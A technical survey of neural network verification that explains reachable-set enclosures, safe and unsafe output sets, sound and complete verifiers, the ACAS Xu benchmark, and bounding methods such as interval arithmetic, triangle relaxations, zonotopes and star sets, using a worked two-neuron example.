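# Certifying neural network outputs by overapproximation, and what to do when an output falls outside the certified set

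## Reachable outputs, safe outputs and the three verdicts of a verifier

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove what a trained network can and cannot output over a whole range of inputs. A typical claim is "for every input in this set, the output stays below this limit". Demand comes mainly from aviation, robotics and other fields where a network may control a machine. Training fits a network to a finite number of examples, and nobody writes down the rule it will follow on other inputs. A verifier, the program that does the proving, treats the trained network as a fixed mathematical function and analyzes it directly.

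### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. The most common activation in verified networks is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, writes a layer's output as ReLU(WV + B), where W is the layer's weight matrix, V is the vector of the previous layer's values, B is the bias vector, and ReLU is applied to each entry. The last layer often omits the ReLU so that outputs can be negative. Together, the layers form one function f from input vectors to output vectors.

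A ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero. As long as no neuron switches between these two modes, the network is a linear function plus a constant, which is easy to analyze. Analysis is harder when some neurons are unstable, meaning that their input can be negative or positive depending on the network's input. With n unstable neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of modes to consider.

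Two unstable neurons are enough for a useful example. Let the network have a single input x between −1 and 1, and let

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5).

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 0.5) | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

When x is below 0, both neurons return zero, and so does the network. From 0 to 0.5, only the first neuron is active and f(x) = x. Above 0.5, both are active and f(x) = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0, so the network's outputs fill exactly the interval [0, 0.5].

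### What "safe" means, and why tests cannot prove it

The input set X contains the inputs that need a guarantee, here [−1, 1]. The reachable set R = f(X) contains all outputs that the network produces on X, here [0, 0.5]. A specification divides the possible outputs into a safe set S, which it allows, and an unsafe set U, which is everything else. In *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017) define a network as safe exactly when R and U have no point in common, which means that R lies entirely inside S.

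In this field, calling an output "safe" means only that it belongs to the set S. A person has to choose S, and the mathematics cannot be used to check whether they chose well.

In the example, let S contain every output up to some upper limit. With a limit of 0.8 or 0.6, the network is safe because its output never exceeds 0.5. With a limit of 0.4, it is unsafe because the input 0.5 produces an output above the limit. An input in X whose output is unsafe is called a counterexample, and one counterexample is enough to prove the network unsafe.

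Suppose a tester who doesn't know the formula checks eleven inputs, spaced 0.2 apart from −1 to 1, against the output limit of 0.4. The highest outputs, at inputs 0.4 and 0.6, are exactly 0.4, so every test passes. Yet every input strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 breaks the limit. A finer grid would catch this fault, but it would still leave infinitely many untested inputs between any two neighbouring points. Xiang and colleagues make the same point about practical applications, where the number of possible inputs is essentially infinite. To get a proof from a grid, the tester also needs to know something about how the function behaves between the points (in this case, that its slope is never steeper than 1 in either direction), which has to come from analysing the network.

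### Approximating from outside and from inside

We can read R off a graph for two neurons, but computing it exactly for a network of realistic size can take a lot of computation. Most verifiers therefore approximate R, and it matters a great deal whether the approximation includes outputs the network can't produce or misses outputs it can.

An overapproximation of a set contains all of that set and possibly more. An overapproximation of the reachable set is called an enclosure and written R⁺. An underapproximation of a set contains only members of that set, but possibly not all of them. Test results are the most familiar example. The eleven tests above yield the outputs 0, 0.2 and 0.4, which all belong to R but miss the peak.

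An enclosure can prove safety. If R lies inside R⁺, and R⁺ lies inside S, then R lies inside S, whatever its exact shape. Suppose a quick calculation gives the enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] for the example. Under the limit of 0.8, the proof is complete. Under the limit of 0.6, the part of the enclosure between 0.6 and 0.75 lies in U, but no input in X produces any of those outputs, so they are spurious violations. Under the limit of 0.4, the enclosure also extends into U, and this time some input in X does produce an unsafe output. A verifier that has only the enclosure cannot distinguish the last two cases.

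Underapproximations, by contrast, can refute a claim of safety but can't establish one. One example is SobolBox, an entry in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, which has compared verifiers every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces each team's account of its own tool. SobolBox samples inputs across X, runs optimisers from the most promising ones to push the outputs towards their extremes, and reports that the property holds if the range it has found does not overlap U. Its developer calls those positive results "high-confidence but unsound". They are unsound because even a good optimiser can miss the true extreme.

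Reluplex uses a similar device for a different purpose. Katz and colleagues sometimes narrow the range of a variable slightly so that a troublesome ReLU stays in one mode. Any counterexample in the narrowed problem is also valid for the original, but the original may still have one even if none turns up in the narrowed problem.

### Three verdicts, and two virtues of a verifier

A verifier can therefore prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or return "unknown" if it does neither. A timeout counts as "unknown". Much of the literature calls the first two verdicts "unsat" and "sat", which confuses newcomers because "sat" means that the property fails. The terms come from treating the search for a counterexample as the problem to solve. If that problem is unsatisfiable, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

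The competition's scoring suggests what the field values. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, an unknown or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools give conflicting verdicts, the one that reports a violation has to produce its counterexample, because the organisers can check it by running the network on it, while there is no such simple check for a claim that no counterexample exists.

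A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. Katz and colleagues use the word more strictly, also requiring every "unsafe" verdict to be correct. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it decides every question. The two properties are independent. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless, and one that chose at random between "safe" and "unsafe" would be complete but not sound.

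Tools combine soundness and completeness in different ways. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradient. It then tries to prove the property by computing bounds on the outputs, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. It is sound in design but incomplete. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, aims to be both sound and complete. According to its developers' description in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), its output bounds always overapproximate the true results, and on ReLU networks it will always reach a true or false answer given enough time.

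Verification can take a long time. Katz and colleagues proved that the verification question for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm that is fast in every case for any NP-complete problem. Their proof uses neurons to carry out logical operations. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU can act as an "or". Using such operations, one can turn any formula of a standard logical type (3-SAT) into a network and a property, so that a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on all networks would therefore also be fast on all 3-SAT formulas.

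Ladner and colleagues describe one of the competition's test sets, which uses this construction to encode 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable formulas as ReLU networks. Because the right verdicts are known in advance, the set can expose bugs in the verifiers.

### Where the method came from

In the late 1970s, before outer approximations were used on neural networks, Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a way to use them to prove properties of computer programs. Their method, called abstract interpretation, runs a program on coarse descriptions of values, such as the signs of numbers, instead of on particular values. The product of two negative numbers is always positive, but the sum of a positive and a negative number could have either sign, so the analysis can't determine the sign of the result. The descriptions lose information but include every possible behaviour, so any behaviour they exclude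 is impossible.

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied the idea to neural networks in 2010. A commentary on their paper, *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”*, describes the case study, a network that predicted the position of an industrial robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. The network had three hidden neurons and was trained on 141 examples. Pulina and Tacchella replaced it with an abstract network, built so that if the abstract network was safe, the real one was too, and ran an existing checking program on the abstract network. When the checker returned a spurious counterexample, they made the abstraction finer and tried again, and they eventually proved the network safe.

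The commentary also raises a reasonable doubt about whether certification is needed, since a step after the network can clamp the output if the aim is only to keep it within fixed bounds. That seems right for one coordinate of a robot arm. Clamping helps less when the acceptable output depends on the input, as it does when two aircraft approach each other.

### ACAS Xu, the standard test case

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes sensor data about the aircraft and a nearby intruder and issues advice on turning. The original design looked up the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified avionics hardware. As an experiment, its developers trained neural networks to replace the table, and the networks fit in less than 3 megabytes. Verifiers analyze an early prototype from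 that experiment.

There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs, which are the intruder's distance, direction and relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

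Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, for the reason the eleven tests above illustrate, and wrote down ten properties to prove instead. The third is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The input set X is a five-dimensional box in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, and both aircraft fly at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in under a second. The unsafe set U consists of all score vectors in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.

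Reluplex proved this property on all 42 networks to which it applied. It proved the first property, which caps the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and much slower, on 41 networks and timed out on four. It refuted the eighth on the one network it concerned. The counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already suggested, and the plan was to retrain the network. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex refuted it on 35 of 36 networks, but further examination found nothing wrong with the networks' behaviour. They are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may keep doing so even when the intruder is far away. A refutation shows that a network and its specification disagree, but people still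 have to decide which to change.

ACAS Xu is still in the competition nine years later. Ladner and colleagues list 186 questions about the 45 networks, with 116 seconds allowed for each question. The original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Each network has about 13,000 parameters, which is small by the competition's current standards. The largest network in the 2026 edition, an image classifier, has 138 million.

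## Which set may be enlarged and which must be shrunk

The previous section's argument that a loose enclosure can certify a network fits on one line. Writing A ⊆ B for "every member of A is also in B":

if R ⊆ R⁺ and R⁺ ⊆ S, then R ⊆ S.

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) states in Lemma 1 that the network is safe if R⁺ and U have no point in common. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) describes the test the same way. *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) uses the containment form. The network is safe if and only if the exact set R meets the condition. When R⁺ replaces R, meeting the condition still proves safety, but a safe network may fail it.

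The proof holds for any number of layers, any activation function and any enclosure shape, as long as R⁺ contains R. If a bug leaves even a small part of R outside the enclosure, the guarantee is lost.

The input set X may be enlarged for the same reason. If a bigger set contains X, the network's outputs on X are among its outputs on the bigger set, so a proof for the bigger set also holds for X. The algorithm in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2018) works on boxes, so it starts by replacing X with the smallest box that contains it.

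Enlarging the input set is another source of false alarms. Suppose the two-neuron network from the previous section must keep its output at or above −0.2. It does so on X = [−1, 1], where its outputs fill [0, 0.5]. Enlarging X to [−1, 2] for convenience adds the input 2, where the output is 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −1. The network then appears to break the rule, although no guarantee was required at 2. The 2017 algorithm of Xiang and colleagues covers X with small boxes that may extend past its edges, but it avoids such false alarms by returning "unsafe" only if the offending input belongs to X.

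### When the enclosure reaches into the unsafe set

If R⁺ is not inside S, the lemma doesn't apply. The violation may be spurious, as with the earlier limit of 0.6, or real, as with 0.4.

Xiang and colleagues encountered the harmless case with a robot arm. They trained a network with five hidden neurons to predict the position of the arm's tip from its two joint angles. The training data covered angles from 75 to 105 degrees, but they wanted the predictions to stay inside a fixed rectangle for all angles from 60 to 120 degrees. Their method divided this larger range into small boxes, ran the network at the centre of each box, and bounded how far the output could move within it. With boxes reaching 0.05 radians either side of the centre, the resulting enclosure of the outputs extended outside the rectangle, and the method returned "uncertain". They then tried 5,000 random inputs and found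 no unsafe output, which suggested that the network was safe but did not prove it. With boxes reaching 0.02 radians, the enclosure fitted inside the rectangle, which proved the network safe. Only the box size had changed, so the earlier violation must have been spurious.

Some such cases remain unresolved. *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems* (2018) examines a network that controls a moving system, and encloses the states the system can reach over time. The enclosure does not overlap the unsafe region up to time 5, so the system is safe for that period. When the period is extended to time 10, the enclosure overlaps the region, and the verdict is "uncertain" even though none of 400 simulated trajectories enters the region.

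*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) calls the overlap between the enclosure and U a "potential spurious region". The overlap is only potentially spurious because it may contain a real violation as well as outputs that the network can't produce.

Sometimes an overlap arises only because a tool simplifies a result it already has. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reachable scores to one interval per class, and defines a classifier as robust when the interval for the right class lies entirely above all the others. That condition is sufficient for the right class to win, but the definition treats it as necessary too. Suppose the right class scores anywhere in [1, 3] and a rival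 anywhere in [0, 2], with the first score always exactly 1 higher than the second. The intervals overlap, yet the right class always wins. The overlap arises because the two intervals form a box that contains pairs such as (1, 2), which the network never outputs.

A property that a verifier fails to prove may still be true. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) states in its main text that when verification fails, at least one input violates the property. This is true of a complete verifier, but FAME relies mostly on bounds that overapproximate the output, and its appendix describes a "don't know" state in which the bounds are too loose to prove a property that is true.

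FAME looks for a small set of pixels that guarantees a classifier's answer, however the other pixels vary within given limits. It removes a pixel from the set only when the bounds certify that the guarantee holds without it, so it correctly keeps the undecided pixels. The resulting explanation is valid, though it may be larger than necessary until a later, more exact stage trims it.

*Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) defends overapproximation because its only possible error is to call a safe system unsafe. A verifier can avoid that error by returning "unknown" when the overapproximation overlaps the unsafe set, but someone still has to decide what to do with the system.

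An enclosure alone can prove a network unsafe in one situation, when R⁺ and S have no point in common. Every output on X is then unsafe, so any input in X is a counterexample. This is Lemma 1 with U in place of S. If the two-neuron network had to output at least 0.8, for example, it would fail on every input in X because the enclosure stops at 0.75, however loose that enclosure is.

When only some of the inputs are bad, refutation requires an underapproximation of R. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (2020) both overapproximates and underapproximates the reachable set, to analyse robustness and non-robustness.

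### What follows from a single output

People also ask whether a single output that a network has just produced is safe. With a limit of 0.8, the whole enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] lies inside S, so every value in it is safe, including values the network never produces. For example, 0.7 is safe even though the network's outputs on X go no higher than 0.5.

We know that 0.7 is safe because it lies in the enclosure R⁺ and we have proved that R⁺ ⊆ S. Without that proof, being in the enclosure would not show that a value is safe. If the limit were 0.6, the value 0.7 would still be in the enclosure but would be unsafe.

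If an output f(x) falls outside the enclosure R⁺, then the input x is outside X, assuming that the running program computes the same function f that the verifier analysed. This follows from the enclosure's soundness. Wang and colleagues call a computed output set sound if it contains the output of every input in X, and complete if each of its members comes from some input in X. An enclosure is sound but usually not complete. The converse of the rule doesn't hold, because an input outside X can still produce an output inside R⁺. The rule also doesn't establish whether the output is safe.

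| Input x | Is x in X? | Output f(x) | Is the output in the enclosure? | Is it at most 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | −1 | no | yes |
| 1.2 | no | −0.2 | yes | yes |
| −5 | no | 0 | yes | yes |

The input 2 can be detected because its output, −1, is outside the enclosure. But −1 is well below the limit, so treating every output outside the enclosure as unsafe would reject a safe output. When S is a simple limit, it makes more sense to compare the output with the limit directly.

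The inputs 1.2 and −5 are also outside X, but their outputs, −0.2 and 0, are inside the enclosure, so checking the outputs doesn't detect them. A tight enough enclosure would exclude −0.2, because the network never outputs that value on X. But −5 can't be detected with any enclosure, because the network outputs 0 for every negative input, including those in X, so every enclosure has to include 0.

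In this example, missing them does no harm, because any output in R⁺ is at most 0.8 whichever input produced it, and S requires only that limit. But when people chose S for a particular X, it may be the wrong requirement for other inputs. In the third ACAS Xu property, the intruder is close and straight ahead, and the unsafe outputs are those in which "clear of conflict" gets the best score. For an intruder many miles away, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice. The score vector would then lie in U and, if the property is proved, outside R⁺, even though the advice was correct, because the specification was never meant for that input. An output can also lie well inside S when its input calls for a different output.

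Some runtime monitors apply the same inference to values inside the network. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) points out that if the stored set contains every pattern from the training data, any pattern the monitor reports as unseen did not occur in that data. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) uses such a report as a warning that an assumption of the safety proof no longer holds.

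### Two readings of "an overapproximated safe set"

"Overapproximating the safe set" is ambiguous. If "safe set" means the outputs the network can produce, a verifier may enlarge it, provided it then proves that everything in the enlarged set is acceptable. If the phrase means the set of acceptable outputs, enlarging it can invalidate the proof, because the larger set may include unacceptable outputs.

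On the harmless reading, it means an overapproximation R⁺ of the reachable set that has been shown to satisfy R⁺ ⊆ S, so all its members are safe.

Taken literally, the phrase means enlarging S itself to a set S⁺. If the true limit is 0.8 and S⁺ is "at most 0.9", then 0.85 belongs to S⁺ but is unsafe, so membership in S⁺ does not certify that an output is safe. Non-membership does show that an output is unsafe, because any value outside S⁺, such as 0.95, is also outside S.

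If the set of allowed outputs has been enlarged, a better enclosure of the reachable set can't fix the error. Suppose the true limit is 0.4 and the enlarged set S⁺ allows outputs up to 0.6. The exact reachable set [0, 0.5] fits inside S⁺, but the input 0.5 produces an output of 0.5, which exceeds the true limit. A verifier that checked against S⁺ would therefore be unsound.

We must shrink the safe set S if membership is to certify that an output is safe. Suppose the true limit is again 0.8 and the certified safe set S⁻ is "at most 0.7". Every value in S⁻ is safe, but 0.75 is also safe and is not certified because it falls outside S⁻. Shrinking S is the same as enlarging the unsafe set U, here from "above 0.8" to "above 0.7".

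This may be where much of the confusion starts. Lemma 1 asks whether the reachable set and the unsafe set are disjoint, and in that form it is sound to enlarge both of them. If two sets don't meet after both have grown, they didn't meet before. In the containment form, the sets form a chain:

R ⊆ R⁺ ⊆ S⁻ ⊆ S.

When a specification is written as a safe set, the reachable set may be enlarged, but the safe set may only be shrunk. Enlarging the safe set is dangerous because it could then include unsafe outputs. The rule "enlarge everything" therefore works only for specifications written as unsafe sets.

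| Approximated set | Example, with a true limit of 0.8 | An output inside it | An output outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R⁺, the enclosure | [−0.5, 0.75] | is safe if R⁺ ⊆ S has been proved; otherwise nothing follows | came from an input outside X; it may be safe or unsafe |
| S⁺, the safe set enlarged | at most 0.9 | may be safe or unsafe | is unsafe |
| S⁻, the safe set shrunk | at most 0.7 | is safe | may be safe or unsafe |
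| U⁺, the unsafe set enlarged | above 0.7 | may be safe or unsafe | is safe |

The two sound approximations reduce the same margin. The example network's highest output on X is 0.5 and the limit is 0.8, so the margin is 0.3. The enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] reduces it by 0.25, and lowering the limit to 0.7 reduces it by another 0.1. The total reduction of 0.35 exceeds the margin, so the enclosure no longer fits inside the certified safe set and the proof fails, although it would have succeeded with either approximation alone.

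Control engineers face this question literally when they design a controller that must keep a system within a safe set. *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers* (2021) builds controllers from both inner and outer approximations. A controller built from an inner approximation respects the original safe set. The paper calls one built from an outer approximation "δ-relaxed". It guarantees only that the system stays within the safe set enlarged by a margin δ, and its control inputs may also exceed their stated limits by up to δ. This is acceptable if, for example, δ is a millimetre and the wall is a metre away. Where it is not, the designer can start with a safe set and input limits already shrunk by δ, so that the relaxed versions still fit inside the originals.

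### When the safe set needs approximating

Often S needs no approximation. If the specification is "the output is at most 0.8", a program can check an output exactly with one comparison. The robot arm's rectangle takes four comparisons, and the third ACAS Xu property takes a few to check whether "clear of conflict" has the lowest of five scores. In these cases only R needs approximation, and replacing S with S⁻ would reduce the margin for no benefit.

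The safety of an output sometimes depends on what happens afterwards. Suppose a network sets the speed of a car 30 metres behind a stationary lorry. A speed v is safe if the car can stop in time, and braking at a rate of a takes a distance of v²/2a. If the brakes achieve 6 metres per second squared on a bad road and 8 on a good one, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 33 metres to stop on the bad road and 25 on the good one. A designer who assumes a good road will allow speeds up to about 22 metres per second. On a bad road, this is an enlarged safe set that includes unsafe speeds. Assuming a bad road lowers the limit to about 19 metres per second, which forbids some speeds that are safe on a good road but ensures that every permitted speed is safe on both.

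*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes allowed states from safe ones, which the car example does not. A state is allowed if it breaks no rule now (the car hasn't hit the lorry). It is safe if the system can also keep obeying the rules from there. The safe set lies inside the allowed set and is much harder to compute. The usual methods for finding it don't generally scale to complex systems with many variables, and the sets they produce may be much smaller than the largest possible safe set.

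*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (2023) contains an example small enough to check by hand. The state (x₁, x₂) must always stay in the triangle defined by x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ ≥ −1 and x₂ ≥ −1. At each step, the state is multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix. The designer knows only that both diagonal entries of the matrix are 1/2 and that the other two are non-negative and add up to 9/5.

The state (0, 1) satisfies all three inequalities. But if the top-right entry is 9/5 and the bottom-left entry is 0, the next state is (1.8, 0.5), whose entries add up to 2.3, so the system leaves the triangle after one step. It is trivial to test whether the current state is in the triangle, but harder to find every starting state that stays inside forever, whichever matrix is the true one.

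The paper therefore bounds that set with an inner and an outer approximation. Every state in the inner set is safe for all the possible matrices. The outer set comes from testing only some of the matrices, so it may include states that another matrix would send out of the triangle. A designer can use any state in the inner set, must reject any state outside the outer set, and can't tell whether the states in between are safe. In this example the outer set isn't much larger than the inner one, so few states are undecided.

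Shrinking a safe set keeps the guarantee for its remaining members, but the smaller set may lack another useful property of the original. *Underapproximating Safe Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2024) studies systems that must stay in an allowed region while they settle towards a resting point. Its method starts from a set already known to be safe and repeatedly adds the allowed states that move into the current set in one step. In the limit, the sets cover every safe starting state. If a set in the sequence is too hard to compute exactly, a smaller set inside it can replace it, because each of the smaller set's members still leads to safe behaviour.

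However, the system may leave the smaller set while remaining safe. For example, a system that halves its state at every step and must stay in [−1, 1] is safe from any state in that interval, so the subset [0.5, 1] is a valid certified safe set. From 0.8 the system moves to 0.4, which is outside the subset but still safe. Checking the certified set at every step will therefore raise a false alarm at 0.4, while checking only the starting state will not.

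The direction of approximation can also depend on whether the designer wants to reach a set or avoid it. *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) studies which states a network controller will steer into a target set at the next step, using only a lower and an upper bound on the network's command. Suppose a vehicle moves along a line, the command moves it forward by between 1 and 2 metres, and the target runs from 5 to 7 metres. Every command within the bounds moves the vehicle into the target if it starts between 4 and 5 metres, and at least one does if it starts between 3 and 6 metres.

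If the target is a parking bay, the designer should trust only positions 4 to 5, the underapproximation, because every command within the bounds reaches the bay from there. If the target is a hole in the road, the designer should avoid all positions from 3 to 6, the overapproximation, because from each of them at least one command within the bounds reaches the hole.

A longer treatment, *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), gives the same two conditions but then says that the larger set helps to check whether states are "guaranteed" to reach an obstacle. This is wrong, because a vehicle starting inside the larger set, at 3.5 metres, might fall into the hole or might stop short of it. The larger set guarantees only that a vehicle starting outside it, such as at 2 metres, cannot reach the hole in one step under any command within the bounds.

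The same logic applies to a network on its own when the analysis works backwards from its outputs. The INVPROP algorithm of Zhang and co-authors (2023) overapproximates a preimage, the set of inputs that lead to given outputs. If the overapproximated preimage of the unsafe outputs U contains no input from X, the network is safe on X.

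## The case for a cheap enclosure

The loose enclosure [−0.5, 0.75] is enough to prove that the two-neuron network's output stays within the limit of 0.8, just as the exact set [0, 0.5] would be. People who favour enclosures that are quick to compute start from this fact. A verifier needs only a set tight enough for the question at hand, and it can often compute one in a single layer-by-layer pass through the network, whereas an exact computation may never finish. They would rather have a guarantee for the cases that the pass settles and accept "unknown" for the rest.

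Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) make this argument at length in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*. The general verification problem is undecidable, but an incomplete verifier can handle any architecture by chaining together sound rules for each type of layer. Singh and colleagues also describe developers who check a network against many specifications, typically that the classification doesn't change near a given test image, and consider it fit for use if a large enough fraction of them hold. One "unknown" lowers the score slightly under this standard, but it matters more when checking a single property of a collision-avoidance network.

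The methods below differ mainly in how much they record about the links between neurons. We compare them on the example f(x) = p − 2q, where p = ReLU(x), q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and x is between −1 and 1.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic stores two numbers for each neuron, a lower and an upper bound. To bound a weighted sum from above, it takes the upper bound of every term with a positive weight and the lower bound of every term with a negative weight. To bound the sum from below, it does the reverse. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the interval of its outputs. In the example:

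- x lies in [−1, 1], so p lies in [ReLU(−1), ReLU(1)] = [0, 1].
- x − 0.5 lies in [−1.5, 0.5], so q lies in [0, 0.5].
- p − 2q is therefore at least 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1 and at most 1 − 2 × 0 = 1.

The enclosure is [−1, 1]. It extends past the limit of 0.8, so the verdict is "unknown".

The intervals for p and q are both exact, but combining them introduces error because they don't record that both neurons take the same input x. The upper end, 1, needs p = 1 and q = 0, but p equals 1 only at x = 1, where q is 0.5. The lower end, −1, needs p = 0 and q = 0.5, but p is 0 only when x is zero or negative, and q is 0.5 only at x = 1. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) gives a simpler example. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although the answer is always zero.

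In return, the method needs about as little computation as a verifier can. It does roughly two calculations for each one the network does, so its running time grows in proportion to the network's. According to Singh and colleagues, many verifiers run it first and use a slower method only if it fails.

### The triangle relaxation

To preserve the link, a verifier can bound each neuron by a formula in its input instead of by fixed numbers. Take an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its graph runs flat from (l, 0) to the origin and then climbs to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this bent line is the triangle with those three points as corners, and three inequalities describe it:

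y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The last of these is the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. (Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, print u + l in the denominator. This must be a slip, since it would mean dividing by zero for p.)

For p, the input is x, with l = −1 and u = 1, so p ≤ (x + 1)/2. For q, the input is x − 0.5, with l = −1.5 and u = 0.5, so q ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5 + 1.5)/2 = (x + 1)/4.

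To find the largest possible output, make p as large and q as small as the triangles allow:

f ≤ (x + 1)/2 − 2·max(0, x − 0.5).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5, where it equals 0.75. After that it equals 1.5 − 1.5x, which falls. To find the smallest possible output, make p small and q large:

f ≥ max(0, x) − 2(x + 1)/4 = max(0, x) − (x + 1)/2.

This falls to −0.5 at x = 0 and then rises. The enclosure is [−0.5, 0.75], so the network's output provably stays below the limit of 0.8.

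The improvement comes from having x in both bounds, so a value of p from one input can no longer be combined with a value of q from a distant input. Some slack remains because the triangles contain points that are not on the ReLU's graph. At x = 0.5, the triangle for p allows 0.75, but the neuron returns 0.5. At x = 0, the triangle for q allows 0.25, but the neuron returns 0. These two errors account for the whole gap between the enclosure and the exact set.

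With two neurons, we can find the extremes by hand. In a deep network, each layer's triangles depend on the layer before, and finding the largest output that satisfies all the inequalities means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Good solvers exist, but a large network may need thousands of these programs. The approximate star set keeps the full triangles and therefore needs the solver. Zonotopes and backward linear bounds replace each triangle with a shape that is easier to compute with.

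### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols. The noise symbols, written ε₁, ε₂ and so on, are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Different neurons can share a symbol, which records how their values are linked. In the example, the input x is ε₁.

Affine layers (weighted sums plus a bias) cause no loss, because the verifier only has to add up the centres and the coefficients. An unstable ReLU does cause a loss. In place of the triangle, DeepZ, the verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018), uses a parallelogram, a sloping band between two parallel lines. Both lines have the slope ω = u/(u − l). The lower one passes through the origin, and the upper one is the top side of the triangle, higher by μ = −ul/(u − l). A new noise symbol stands for the unknown height within the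 band:

y = ωz + μ/2 + (μ/2)·ε_new.

For p, ω is 1/2 and μ is 1/2. For q, ω is 1/4 and μ is 3/8. This gives

p = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂,
q = 0.0625 + 0.25ε₁ + 0.1875ε₃,
p − 2q = 0.125 + 0.25ε₂ − 0.375ε₃.

The symbol ε₁ cancels, and the remaining two symbols can change the output by at most 0.625 in either direction. The enclosure is again [−0.5, 0.75], and computing it doesn't require solving a linear program.

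The match with the triangle is partly luck, because the band for p slopes exactly twice as steeply as the band for q. The parallelogram always contains the triangle, and the extra area usually loosens the bounds. Here, the formula for p allows values down to −0.5, although a ReLU never returns a negative number. According to Lemesle and colleagues, PyRAT runs interval arithmetic alongside the zonotope and keeps only the values that both allow, which removes impossible values like these.

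The amount of computation depends on the number of noise symbols. For a layer with d neurons and m symbols, each operation takes at least on the order of m × d steps, and every unstable neuron adds a symbol that may remain in all later layers. In a network with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, half of them unstable, the last layer would involve about 5,000 symbols and five million coefficients. PyRAT can limit the number of symbols by merging them, which makes the enclosure looser but keeps it sound.

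### The approximate star set

A star set also has a centre and a list of variables with coefficients, but its variables obey a list of linear constraints instead of each ranging freely between −1 and 1, so it can store the triangle exactly. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2019) passes a star through an affine layer by transforming the centre and coefficients, and leaves the constraints unchanged. For each unstable ReLU, it adds one variable and the three inequalities of the triangle.

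In the example, the star begins with one variable, x, and two constraints, x ≥ −1 and x ≤ 1. After the ReLUs it has three variables, x, p and q, and eight constraints. Two linear programs, which maximise and minimise p − 2q, give the interval [−0.5, 0.75].

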